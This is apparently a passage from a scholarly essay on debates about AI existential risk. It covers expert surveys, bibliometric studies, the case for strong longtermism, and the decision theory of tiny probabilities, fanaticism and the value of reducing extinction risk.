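By 2015 a person could be sceptical about the danger and still accept the small-probability argument. In August 2014 a reviewer of *Superintelligence* in *The Economist* wrote that bringing a second intelligent species into the world deserved hard thinking "even if the prospect seems remote". The futurist Martin Ford, whose *Rise of the Robots* (2015) is mainly about unemployment, also doubted that superintelligence was coming soon, but he suggested applying something like Dick Cheney's "1 Percent Doctrine" to it because the implications would be so dramatic.

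Cheney, then the American vice president, had reportedly said after the attacks of September 2001 that if there was a 1% chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty. Treating a 1% danger as a certainty gives it a hundred times the weight that an expected-value calculation would, and leaves no way to rank it below a 50% danger. Ford borrowed this doctrine, which could justify almost any sacrifice, but he wanted only that people take the possibility seriously, and the ordinary calculation supports that well enough. Criticism of the doctrine therefore does not address the calculation.

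Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, made the most famous reply in March 2015. He said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Since nobody lives on Mars, there is nothing useful to do about crowding there now. Ng's joke is about whether early work can help, so someone could think that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity by 2100 and still agree with him. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. *Concrete Problems* is also a partial answer to Ng, because researchers could study all five of its problems on existing machines.

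Other participants listed experts who shared their view. The writer Ramez Naam had listed AI researchers who dismissed the danger, and Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* replied with a list of eminent researchers who did not. The blog included only people such as professors with many highly cited papers and established scientists in industry. Such a list can refute the claim that no serious researcher is worried, but it can't show what proportion are, because the compiler searched for worried researchers.

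In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had a one-question survey sent to 193 fellows of the main American association for AI. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that, of the 80 who answered, nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. That September Etzioni reported in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

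Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Allan Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale and a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was surprised that Etzioni counted this as a lack of concern. Etzioni had called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that it was no threat. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by that logic, people should also ignore climate change.

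They added that Bostrom had asked experts about the danger, and that more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out badly. This figure includes outcomes that are bad on balance as well as existential catastrophes, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Bostrom had also not claimed that superintelligence was close. He wrote that this was "no part of the argument" of his book, and he thought the experts in his survey had given too little weight to later arrival dates.

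Dafoe and Russell made two comparisons with nuclear power. The first was that a person who studies the dangers of AI need not be ignoring its benefits, just as an engineer who studies meltdowns is not ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity. The second was that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The first comparison works well. The second shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but experts have also been wrong in the other direction, as Good was when he expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

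Etzioni's results do not put the danger below the range that safety engineers work with. Suppose that each answer is equally likely to be right, so that superintelligence has a 7.5% chance of arriving within 25 years, and suppose that it would then have a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The 5% is an arbitrary figure for illustration. The chance of a catastrophe from a machine built in that period is

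0.075 × 0.05 = 0.00375

or about 1 in 270, and 7.5% of Etzioni's sample was only six people. Someone who wants to reach a tiny probability has to argue that the second figure is far lower than 5%, and the survey contains no question about it.

Etzioni apologised in November for having quoted an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed with Dafoe and Russell that journalists had misrepresented Bostrom's work. They still disagreed about urgency, a narrower dispute than the headlines suggested. Etzioni had told Inverse that the danger was reasonable to think about over 50 to 100 years, but not urgent. Whether it was urgent depended on how long preparation would take, which neither side estimated. If superintelligence was fifty years away and preparation needed ten, waiting would do little harm and later researchers would know more about the machines, but if preparation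 needed fifty, researchers had to start at once.

### Counting the literature

Jehn and colleagues made the largest count of the research that followed. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, for documents containing the phrase "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and found 3,437 about dangers of all kinds.

Jehn and colleagues then used a program to group the documents by their references. Two documents counted as similar if they cited the same works, and a shared reference counted for less if many other documents also cited it. They dropped documents that had little or nothing in common with the rest, then read titles and abstracts to find groups about something else. In some papers, "existential risk" referred to a person's illness. They kept 1,105 documents for the review, about a third of the original set.

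The papers fell into ten clusters: the foundations of the field, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and biotechnology. AI had the most papers, followed closely by climate change. Nuclear war did not form a cluster, although people have studied it for as long as climate change. The AI cluster overlaps heavily with the foundations cluster, probably because many early writers on existential risk were especially interested in AI. It also includes papers arguing that the danger from AI is exaggerated and that nuclear weapons or biotechnology deserve more attention.

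The number of documents rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, or roughly 23% a year on average. These yearly figures seem to refer to the smaller set, since even 150 documents every year would total only 2,100. The figures still include some false positives and some papers that mention the terms only in passing. Jehn and colleagues found the same growth in an older bibliography that researchers had sorted by hand. The one clear dip came in 2020, when papers increased on pandemics but not on most other dangers.

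The field has grown rapidly from almost nothing but is still small. About 60% of the publications come from the United States and Britain. About three quarters of the authors are men, including all ten of the most prolific. A few people write most of the papers in the clusters on foundations and food security, where the two most prolific authors, Seth Baum and David Denkenberger, do most of their work. The AI cluster has no such dominant group. Several of the researchers who compiled these figures belong to institutions included in the count, such as the Cambridge centre. This may explain why they so readily recommend new conferences and journals, but they published their data and code for others to check.

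Searching for two phrases also misses many papers. According to Jehn and colleagues, the literature relevant to these risks is much larger than the literature that uses the terms. For example, a computer scientist can spend years studying reward hacking, in which an AI system earns reward without doing the intended task, without using the term "existential risk".

A count of existential-risk papers is too narrow to measure work on AI safety. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched more widely, for papers from 1985 to 2019 on technical safety, ethics and policy, and found a significant increase in research from 2015. But the topic that contributed most to the growth was interpretability, the attempt to explain why a system gave a particular answer. A bank or a hospital may need such explanations for everyday reasons. Reward hacking and safe interruption, which bear more directly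 on loss of control, received much less attention, so a count of AI-safety papers is too broad to measure concern about extinction. Juric and colleagues also found that researchers left a considerable amount of interesting work in preprints, blogs and the comments beneath them, and that some organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, kept most of their work unpublished for security reasons.

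### What the peer-reviewed papers contain

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, focused more on what papers about AI existential risk assume than on how many there are. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases that admit only selected journals, for papers linking AI with phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 entries, or 188 after removing duplicates. Of these, 110 looked relevant from their abstracts, and 81 remained after closer reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

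They found little agreement about where the danger is supposed to come from. Many authors define AI by comparing it with people, often using the Turing test or a contest such as chess. Many also bring in consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and tend to assume that machines will acquire these without explaining how. Authors often switch from AI to AGI without defining AGI, which is why Bareis and colleagues call it a mindset rather than a theory. This criticism is fair to the papers that make consciousness part of the danger, but it does not apply to Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's arguments, which require only a machine that is good at achieving its goals.

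Predicted dates varied just as much. Several papers cite a survey in which experts on average gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2061. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Alexey Turchin gave human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving within a few years and assumed that it would be an existential risk from the start. Some authors expect a sudden leap to superintelligence, while others think nobody can predict how AI will develop.

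Bareis and colleagues found such numbers "very widespread" and object to them strongly. They argue that an author who gives a figure looks like an expert and implicitly demands action, even if the figure rests on very little. They also complain that almost none of the papers discuss what AI depends on, such as chips, electricity, investment and the companies that own the machines. One of their few exceptions is David Thorstad, who argues in one of the 81 papers that hardware is improving more slowly and research is getting harder, so it would take extraordinary evidence to support the growth claims behind an intelligence explosion.

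The choice of databases affects these findings. Bareis and colleagues wanted papers that had passed strict review, which is a reasonable basis for judging an academic debate. But that choice leaves out *Superintelligence*, a book, and *Concrete Problems*, a preprint. It also leaves out papers from machine-learning conferences, where researchers usually report experiments, if the databases don't cover them or the papers lack the search phrases. The finding that the literature is speculative and detached from real systems therefore partly reflects what the search excluded. Bareis and colleagues concede that critics of the existential-risk literature also seem to publish outside the two databases, so the exclusion affects both sides.

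They describe most of their results with words like "many" and "a considerable proportion" instead of counts, so a reader cannot tell whether 20 or 60 of the 81 papers rely on machine consciousness.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, which shows that many authors give precise probabilities with little support. A badly supported estimate can be too low as well as too high. One of the lower estimates they criticise comes from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, who suggest that AI agents built on language models could reduce the risk from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Even at that level of risk, the expected loss in a population of 8 billion is 4 million lives.

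## Longtermism and the decision theory of tiny probabilities, 2019 to 2026

A 0.05% risk of losing 8 billion lives justifies some spending, but the same money might still do more good in a malaria programme. The Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) made that comparison in *The case for strong longtermism* and concluded that reducing the risk from AI does far more good once future people are counted. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, and strong longtermism holds that they are the most important feature of our choices today. The case depends partly on how to weigh tiny probabilities. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had explored that question with stories about a mugger who demands money by citing enormous but very improbable stakes. By 2021 philosophers were proving what anyone who refuses to pay the mugger has to accept.

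### The case for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill take the far future to begin about 100 years from now. They argue that in the most important decisions people face, such as how a society or a donor spends money and which career a graduate chooses, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the next century.

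"The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, uses insecticide-treated bed nets as its benchmark. The nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The paper needs three premises to argue that spending on the long-term future does more good than this.

1. The expected number of future people is vast.
2. Some things people can do now would change the far future lastingly and for the better.
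3. A life matters equally whenever someone lives it.

They use three estimates of the expected number of future lives to support the first premise. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years with 10 billion lives per century. The low estimate is 10¹⁸. The main estimate is 10²⁴, which they consider conservative because even a slight chance of settling the galaxy would make the expected number far higher.

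The second premise needs defending because most effects fade over time. Greaves and MacAskill look for "persistent states", conditions that last for a very long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. Rule by a superintelligent machine might be another, because such a machine could survive indefinitely by copying itself.

They then estimate what spending on AI safety would achieve. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1%, well below the 1% to 10% that they take expert judgement to support. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. The reduction in risk is

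0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Each $100 is a ten-millionth of the budget, so it lowers the risk by one in a trillion. The table gives the expected number of lives that $100 saves, or an equivalent benefit, for this and two other dangers.

| Expected future lives | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness | Asteroid detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main) | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |
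| 10¹⁸ (low) | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

Only AI safety beats the bed nets on all three estimates, but it also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, whereas Greaves and MacAskill concede that they have no hard quantitative evidence for what AI safety work achieves. They argue that the figures would have to be unreasonably low to reverse the result. On the restricted estimate, $1 billion spent on AI safety would do as much good as bed nets if it prevented one in 400,000 of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. That condition is very undemanding, but nobody could measure so small an effect, and the spending might raise the risk instead. Greaves and MacAskill think it overly pessimistic to insist that safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

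The estimate depends heavily on whether future people count. If only the 8 billion people alive now count, $100 of AI safety work saves 0.008 lives, about a third of what the same amount spent on bed nets saves. With a baseline risk of 1% instead of 0.1%, it would save 0.08 lives, more than bed nets.

Greaves and MacAskill also use AI to answer people who do not think the absence of future people is a loss. A machine that took over might fill the galaxy with other conscious machines, whose lives could go well or badly. If machines can be conscious, improving those lives matters even to someone indifferent to extinction. The third premise is harder to drop, because even a modest discount on future welfare defeats the argument.

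To show that people *ought* to choose what is best for the far future, they add the principle that one ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral prohibition applies. The principle allows absolute limits, so it does not justify atrocities for the sake of the future.

### Society's chances and a donor's chances

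Greaves and MacAskill count fanaticism among the weakest points of their case. They imagine a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 will die. They accept that saving the 1,000 seems at least permissible.

They reply that the probabilities in their argument are not so small, at least for society as a whole. People wear helmets to cycle 35 miles and seat belts to drive 500 miles, although each journey carries only about a one in a million risk of death. They argue that if these precautions are not fanatical, neither is their AI programme, which has a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe.

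That reply does not help an individual donor as much. At the same rate, a gift of $10,000 has a one in 10 billion chance of making the difference. The only everyday comparison they suggest is wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear seat belts for that reason.

Still, 100,000 such gifts add up to the $1 billion programme. If the programme is reasonable, it would be odd for every contribution to it to be unreasonable. Greaves and MacAskill trust the intuition about society and distrust the one about the donor. They also argue, more tentatively, that a theory that avoids fanaticism altogether may have unacceptable implications. This argument relies on a paradox that had circulated since 2020.

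### A thousand good trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) introduce the paradox with a dying man who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the man has a ticket for an unimaginably long happy life, with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

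The same thing happens with fewer trades if each costs a little more. Suppose that an official has a rescue plan that will certainly save 1,000 people. Someone offers her another plan, which saves ten times as many but is 1% less likely to work. She accepts, and the offers continue on the same terms. After 1,000 trades the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000043

or about 4 in 100,000.

| Trades | Lives saved if the plan works | Chance that it works |
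|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10³ | 100% |
| 1 | 10⁴ | 99% |
| 10 | 10¹³ | 90% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰³ | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰³ | 0.004% |

Another 1,000 trades would reduce the chance to about one in 540 million, and 1,000 more to one in 12 trillion. Each trade looks like an improvement, yet the official has given up the certainty of saving 1,000 people for almost no chance of saving anyone.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond.

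- **Recklessness:** accept the whole series. For any sure good and any probability, however tiny, some large enough prize is worth the gamble. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** refuse a trade somewhere. At that point no prize, however large, makes up for a slight loss of probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** accept each trade but deny that the last plan is better than the first. One then has to give up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, A is better than C.

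The exact numbers do not matter, because however small a "slight" loss of probability is, a finite number of such losses leads from certainty to any chance above zero.

### The price of each response

Someone who gives up transitivity can prefer the second plan to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. She might then pay a small fee for each exchange and end up with the plan she started with, but less money. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside, though they accept that the difficulties with the other two options are a reason to take it more seriously.

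Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity with a case that starts with small numbers. Timidity may seem more sensible when the prizes are enormous, since even a slight loss in the probability of saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives is hardly trivial. In their case, a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer changes it so that, when it works, it nearly always saves 10,000, but one time in a hundred it saves 999. A second change makes it nearly always save 100,000, but in the same rare failure it saves 998. Each change loses at most one life, and 99 times in 100 when the machine works, it multiplies the number saved by ten. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. For some numbers like these, a timid person must say that the final machine is no better than the original.

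Timid people also have to care about what happens in places they cannot affect. Suppose that a small project would create *n* happy lives with a tiny probability *q*. A large project would create *N* happy lives, a trillion times as many, with a probability *p* a trillion times greater than *q*. The large project seems obviously better. Now suppose that a distant galaxy contains *n* happy people in exactly the cases where the large project would succeed.

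| Total happy lives | Probability *p* | Probability *q* | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy alone | *n* | 0 | 0 |
| Galaxy and small project | *n* | *n* | 0 |
| Galaxy and large project | *n* + *N* | 0 | 0 |

With the galaxy included, the small project gives a probability of *p* + *q* that *n* people exist. The large project gives a slightly lower probability that vastly more people exist. A timid person sometimes refuses this kind of trade, so for some values of *n*, *p* and *q* she must deny that the large project is better. Her choice between two local projects therefore depends on people she cannot help.

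Timidity also permits some strange gambles. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report that the past was equally happy, but cannot quite disprove a conspiracy theory that it was horrible. If value has an upper limit and the official history is true, the world is already close to that limit, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. A timid planner might therefore prefer a policy that helps just a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

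Recklessness has its own paradox, the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The gamble saves 2 lives if heads first comes up on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite. Every actual result is finite, so a person who maximises expected lives considers the gamble better than any result it could produce, and would always give up her result to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless person faces a version of this paradox, even if she does not use expected value.

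A reckless decision-maker, who would take any gamble for a large enough finite prize, is also likely to become obsessed with infinite prizes, since these surely justify any gamble too. A reckless civilisation might have enough resources to build a paradise but spend nearly all of them looking for a way to create infinite value. Each failure would make success seem less likely, but never impossible.

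Someone unsure which response is right could average the theories by expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that if she gives a reckless theory any weight, the average has no upper limit either, so she becomes reckless too. They treat this as a possible objection to averaging, since she could instead follow the theory she finds most likely.

### Fanaticism on its own merits

Most people who accept fanaticism do so because it follows from maximising expected value. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), argues for it without assuming expected value. He imagines a donor who could give $2,000 and be certain of saving one person from malaria. She could instead fund research into running human minds on an exotic form of matter, and her gift would have perhaps a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson says his own intuition is against funding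 the research, but he does not trust it because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than a safe one.

This evidence applies to both sides. If people cannot judge a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰, they may be no better at judging whether saving 10⁵⁰⁰ lives is ten times as good as saving 10⁴⁹⁹. The paradox depends on people judging that each larger prize is better.

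Wilkinson's stronger arguments concern consistency. One adapts Parfit's objection that, if we judge a population by its average happiness, whether we should have a child depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that people who deny fanaticism face the same problem, because their rankings also depend on remote events that they cannot affect. His final argument is that these people must often refuse to rank one option above another even when they know that they would rank it higher after learning more, whatever they learned.

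In *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell tested the principles behind these arguments. The distant-galaxy argument relies on Separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected people to two options never changes which is better. Russell shows that this principle leads to a contradiction, even though it is very plausible.

Let *W* be the St Petersburg gamble and *w* the number of lives it actually produces. One more coin toss defines two other lotteries, *X* and *Y*.

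| Lottery | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | *w* | *w* |
| *X* | 1 | 2*w* − 1 |
| *Y* | 2*w* − 1 | 1 |
| *X* and *Y* together | 2*w* | 2*w* |

*X* has a ½ chance of producing 1 life, a ¼ chance of 3, a ⅛ chance of 7, and so on. *W* has the same chances of producing 2, 4, 8 and so forth, so it is clearly better than *X*, and better than *Y* for the same reason. If one lottery is held here and another in a distant galaxy, Separability implies that two copies of *W* that share the same coin tosses are better than *X* and *Y* together. But both combinations always produce the same number of lives, 2*w*.

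If only the number of happy lives matters, Separability is false, so nobody can use it in full generality to refute timidity. Russell finds a similar fault in Wilkinson's argument from learning, but he also finds that restricted versions of Separability and of the principle behind Wilkinson's argument still support fanaticism. This seems enough to keep the distant-galaxy case troubling, because that case involves only three possible outcomes and no infinite lottery. Russell does not know whether fanaticism is true, and he thinks all the consistent views are very strange.

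Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that people cannot fully satisfy their intuitions against fanaticism. Someone who accepts this could still avoid being a fanatic by holding that it is rational to choose either the sure thing or the long shot.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Perhaps the simplest way to refuse the mugger is to treat very improbable outcomes as if they could not happen. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosophers Nick Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) have revived the idea. Monton calls it Nicolausian discounting.

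Defenders of ignoring tiny probabilities have to choose a threshold, and their choice determines what the rule implies for AI. If they ignore probabilities of making a difference below one in 10,000, even the $1 billion programme counts for nothing. With a threshold of one in a million, the programme counts but the $10,000 gift does not. With a threshold of one in a trillion, both count, and only cases like Balfour's one-in-a-quadrillion pint are excluded. It is hard to see what could make one of these thresholds correct. Any threshold would also count a chance just above it in full while ignoring a nearly equal chance just below it.

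The result of applying the rule also depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and someone divides this into 100,000 equally likely ways it could happen. Each has a probability of one in 10 million. If she ignores anything below one in a million, she can ignore every one of them and conclude there is no risk.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call tail discounting. For each outcome, the decision-maker considers the probability of getting a result at least that bad, or at least that good, rather than the probability of that outcome alone. If this probability is below the threshold, the outcome serves only to break ties. The 100,000 stories then count together, since they all end in extinction. But the repaired rule is still extremely timid near the threshold. Under it, a chance just above the threshold of creating one life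 is at least as good as a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives.

Smith's rule may not stop the mugger. According to Wilkinson, Smith prefers a version in which, if a gamble has finitely many outcomes, the threshold for ignoring an outcome is always lower than the probability of the least likely one, so none are ignored. This version deals with the St Petersburg gamble, which has infinitely many outcomes, but a mugger who makes a single promise can still persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet.

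Petra Kosonen, another philosopher, has raised the problem that someone who ignores tiny probabilities is open to exploitation through a series of trades. Suppose that she ignores risks below one in a million, and a stranger offers her a penny to take a one in 2 million risk of death. She accepts, because the penny is certain and the risk counts for nothing. If she accepts a million such offers, she earns £10,000 and has a

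1 − (1 − 1/2,000,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

chance of dying along the way.

She can avoid this by judging the whole series as a single choice. But then she needs to know which choices belong together, including future ones and perhaps other people's. The donor faces the same question, since the $10,000 is negligible alone but matters as part of the programme.

### Risk aversion and bounded utility

A cautious person might reject long shots without ignoring any probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known theory of this kind, risk-weighted expected utility. On her theory, a chance *p* of something worth *u*, with nothing otherwise, is worth

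*r*(*p*) × *u*

where *r* is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², for example, an even chance has a weight of only a quarter, and a one in a million chance has a weight of one in a trillion.

This makes long shots much less attractive, but Beckstead and Thomas point out that it does not rule them out. If value has no upper limit, the mugger only has to promise a million times more than before.

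Greaves and MacAskill argue that risk aversion can even strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes. If a programme raises humanity's chance of survival from 99.9% to 99.901%, then with *r*(*p*) = *p*², the weight on survival rises by about 0.00002, twice as much as the probability does. But their claim is less secure when most of the value lies in an unlikely outcome. If a vast future has only a one in 1,000 chance of happening, a slight rise in that chance gets about a five-hundredth of the weight it would get in a standard expected value calculation. Someone averse to risk might therefore care more about preventing extinction and less about settling the galaxy.

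Many economists avoid fanaticism by putting a ceiling on utility instead. They can accept that saving more lives is always better, but hold that each further life makes less difference to what a person should risk. This form of timidity gives consistent answers about the St Petersburg gamble, which is an advantage over recklessness.

However, the ceiling also affects ordinary gambles. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to the ceiling, and she must choose between two bets on a coin. The first gives her 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the ceiling is low enough, she has to choose the first bet, even though the second is far better if she wins and hardly worse if she loses.

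A blog post about the devil's offer, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), recommends setting the whole theory aside when values become huge. It argues that people managed without the theory for most of history, and that it is not irrational to drop a tool that leads to paradox. That may be good advice for someone in Pascal's position, but it doesn't specify how large the values must be. It also doesn't help those who rely on astronomical numbers, because they need the theory to show that a tiny reduction in risk outweighs a guaranteed benefit.

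### Which probabilities the results concern

None of these theories gives a sensible person a reason to ignore a baseline risk of a few per cent. A 1% chance that 8 billion people die is far above any threshold discussed here, and one need not be a fanatic to worry about it. Someone who refuses to pay Pascal's mugger and holds that value has an upper bound can still pay a good deal to lower that risk.

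It is less clear how she should treat a very small *reduction* in such a risk. Suppose she ignores probabilities below one in a million, the baseline risk is 0.1%, and her $10,000 gift lowers it by one in 10 billion. If she applies the threshold to the difference she makes, the gift is worthless. Tail discounting instead applies the threshold to the possible states of the world. Extinction has a probability of about 0.1% whether or not she gives, which is well above the threshold, so the reduction counts at essentially its full value. Counting only people alive today, the gift saves 0.8 lives in expectation, compared with 2.5 from bed nets.

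Greaves and MacAskill give a reason to prefer the second approach in their discussion of people's dislike of uncertain odds. They argue that an altruist should care about how the world turns out, not about her own part in it. If they are right, the tiny chance that one person makes the difference is much less of a problem than it seems.

A threshold weakens the argument from astronomical stakes more. Greaves and MacAskill note that one could reach their low estimate of 10¹⁸ lives with a one in a billion chance that humanity settles the solar system. A person who ignores chances below one in a million would leave that future out. She would include it if she gave it a probability of 0.1%, so the dispute then depends more on evidence about the future than on decision theory.

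The arguments for fanaticism do not show that anyone should accept the gambles that longtermists actually propose. Fanaticism requires only that for any chance of success, however small, some prize is large enough to justify the gamble, and that prize may be larger than anything the universe can supply. After 49 of the official's tenfold trades, the prize reaches 10⁵² lives, the largest number of future lives in Bostrom's 2013 calculation, and her chance of success is still 61%.

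She would need about 2,300 trades, each lowering the probability by 1%, to get from saving 1,000 people for certain to a one in 10 billion chance of saving 10²⁴ lives. Each trade could make the prize only about 2% larger. It looks absurd to turn down a tenfold gain to avoid a 1% loss of probability, but not to turn down a 2% gain. She could therefore accept every tenfold trade, and so be a fanatic in principle, but still choose to save the 1,000 people.

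## Disputes over the size of the stakes, 2020 to 2026

Even someone who accepts every argument for fanaticism needs to know how large the stakes are. Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill mostly assumed that if humanity avoids extinction now, it gains much of its potential future. But humanity could survive one catastrophe and go extinct in the next. Since 2020 philosophers have tried to estimate how much of the future one generation can secure, and on one simple model it is a single century.

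### What a safer century is worth

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a model that he credits to Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity gains the value of a century only if it survives to the end of it, so the expected value of the whole future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

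If the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only 4 centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose that an action removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth this century plus the expected value of everything afterwards:

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*

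The action is therefore worth

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction adds the same value whether the risk is high or low, because a higher risk means more danger to remove but less future to gain. If the risk is 20% in every century, halving it for this century raises the value of the future from 4 centuries to 4.5. If the risk is 2%, the value rises from 49 centuries to 49.5, which is also a gain of half a century. Removing all of this century's risk gains one century, even if the universe could support people for billions of years.

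On this model, removing a given share of the risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, and removing a fixed amount is worth less when the risk is high. A reduction of one in 100,000, for example, is worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2% a century than when it is 20%. This contradicts the usual assumption that a high risk strengthens the case for reducing it.

The model also changes the comparison with bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion of AI safety work would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. With 10 billion lives in each century and a constant total risk of 20%, that saves

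10 billion × 1/100,000 ÷ 0.2 = 500,000 lives

On their most restricted estimate of the future, the same work would save a billion lives. The cost per life rises from $1 to $2,000, still half the cost of saving one with bed nets. So the model removes the astronomical advantage of AI safety, but it doesn't show that the money would do more good in a malaria programme.

Thorstad also considers cases in which later centuries become more valuable, as they might if the population grows. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, as a multiple of the value of the present century.

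| Value of later centuries | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows in proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Grows with the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Cubic growth might occur if people spread through space in all directions at a steady speed. Even then, a constant risk of 20% per century keeps the value modest, because humanity would probably die out before most of the growth. Lowering the risk in every future century also adds little. If the risk starts at 20%, permanently cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, is worth only five-ninths of a century.

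### A time of perils

People who think existential risk is high now can still argue that the stakes are astronomical if they accept what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. The hypothesis is that this high risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the coming period.

Suppose the risk is 20% a century during the time of perils and much lower afterwards. The table again gives the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

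| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

When the action's value is large, nearly all of it comes from the safe period. The action gains that value only if it prevents a catastrophe this century and humanity then survives the rest of the perilous period. The hypothesis therefore restores astronomical stakes only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is extremely low. If the risk fell to one in a million after two centuries, the same action would be worth about 16,000 centuries.

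Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second is almost certain to die whatever she does, and may as well enjoy the time she has.

### Ord's reasons and Thorstad's doubts

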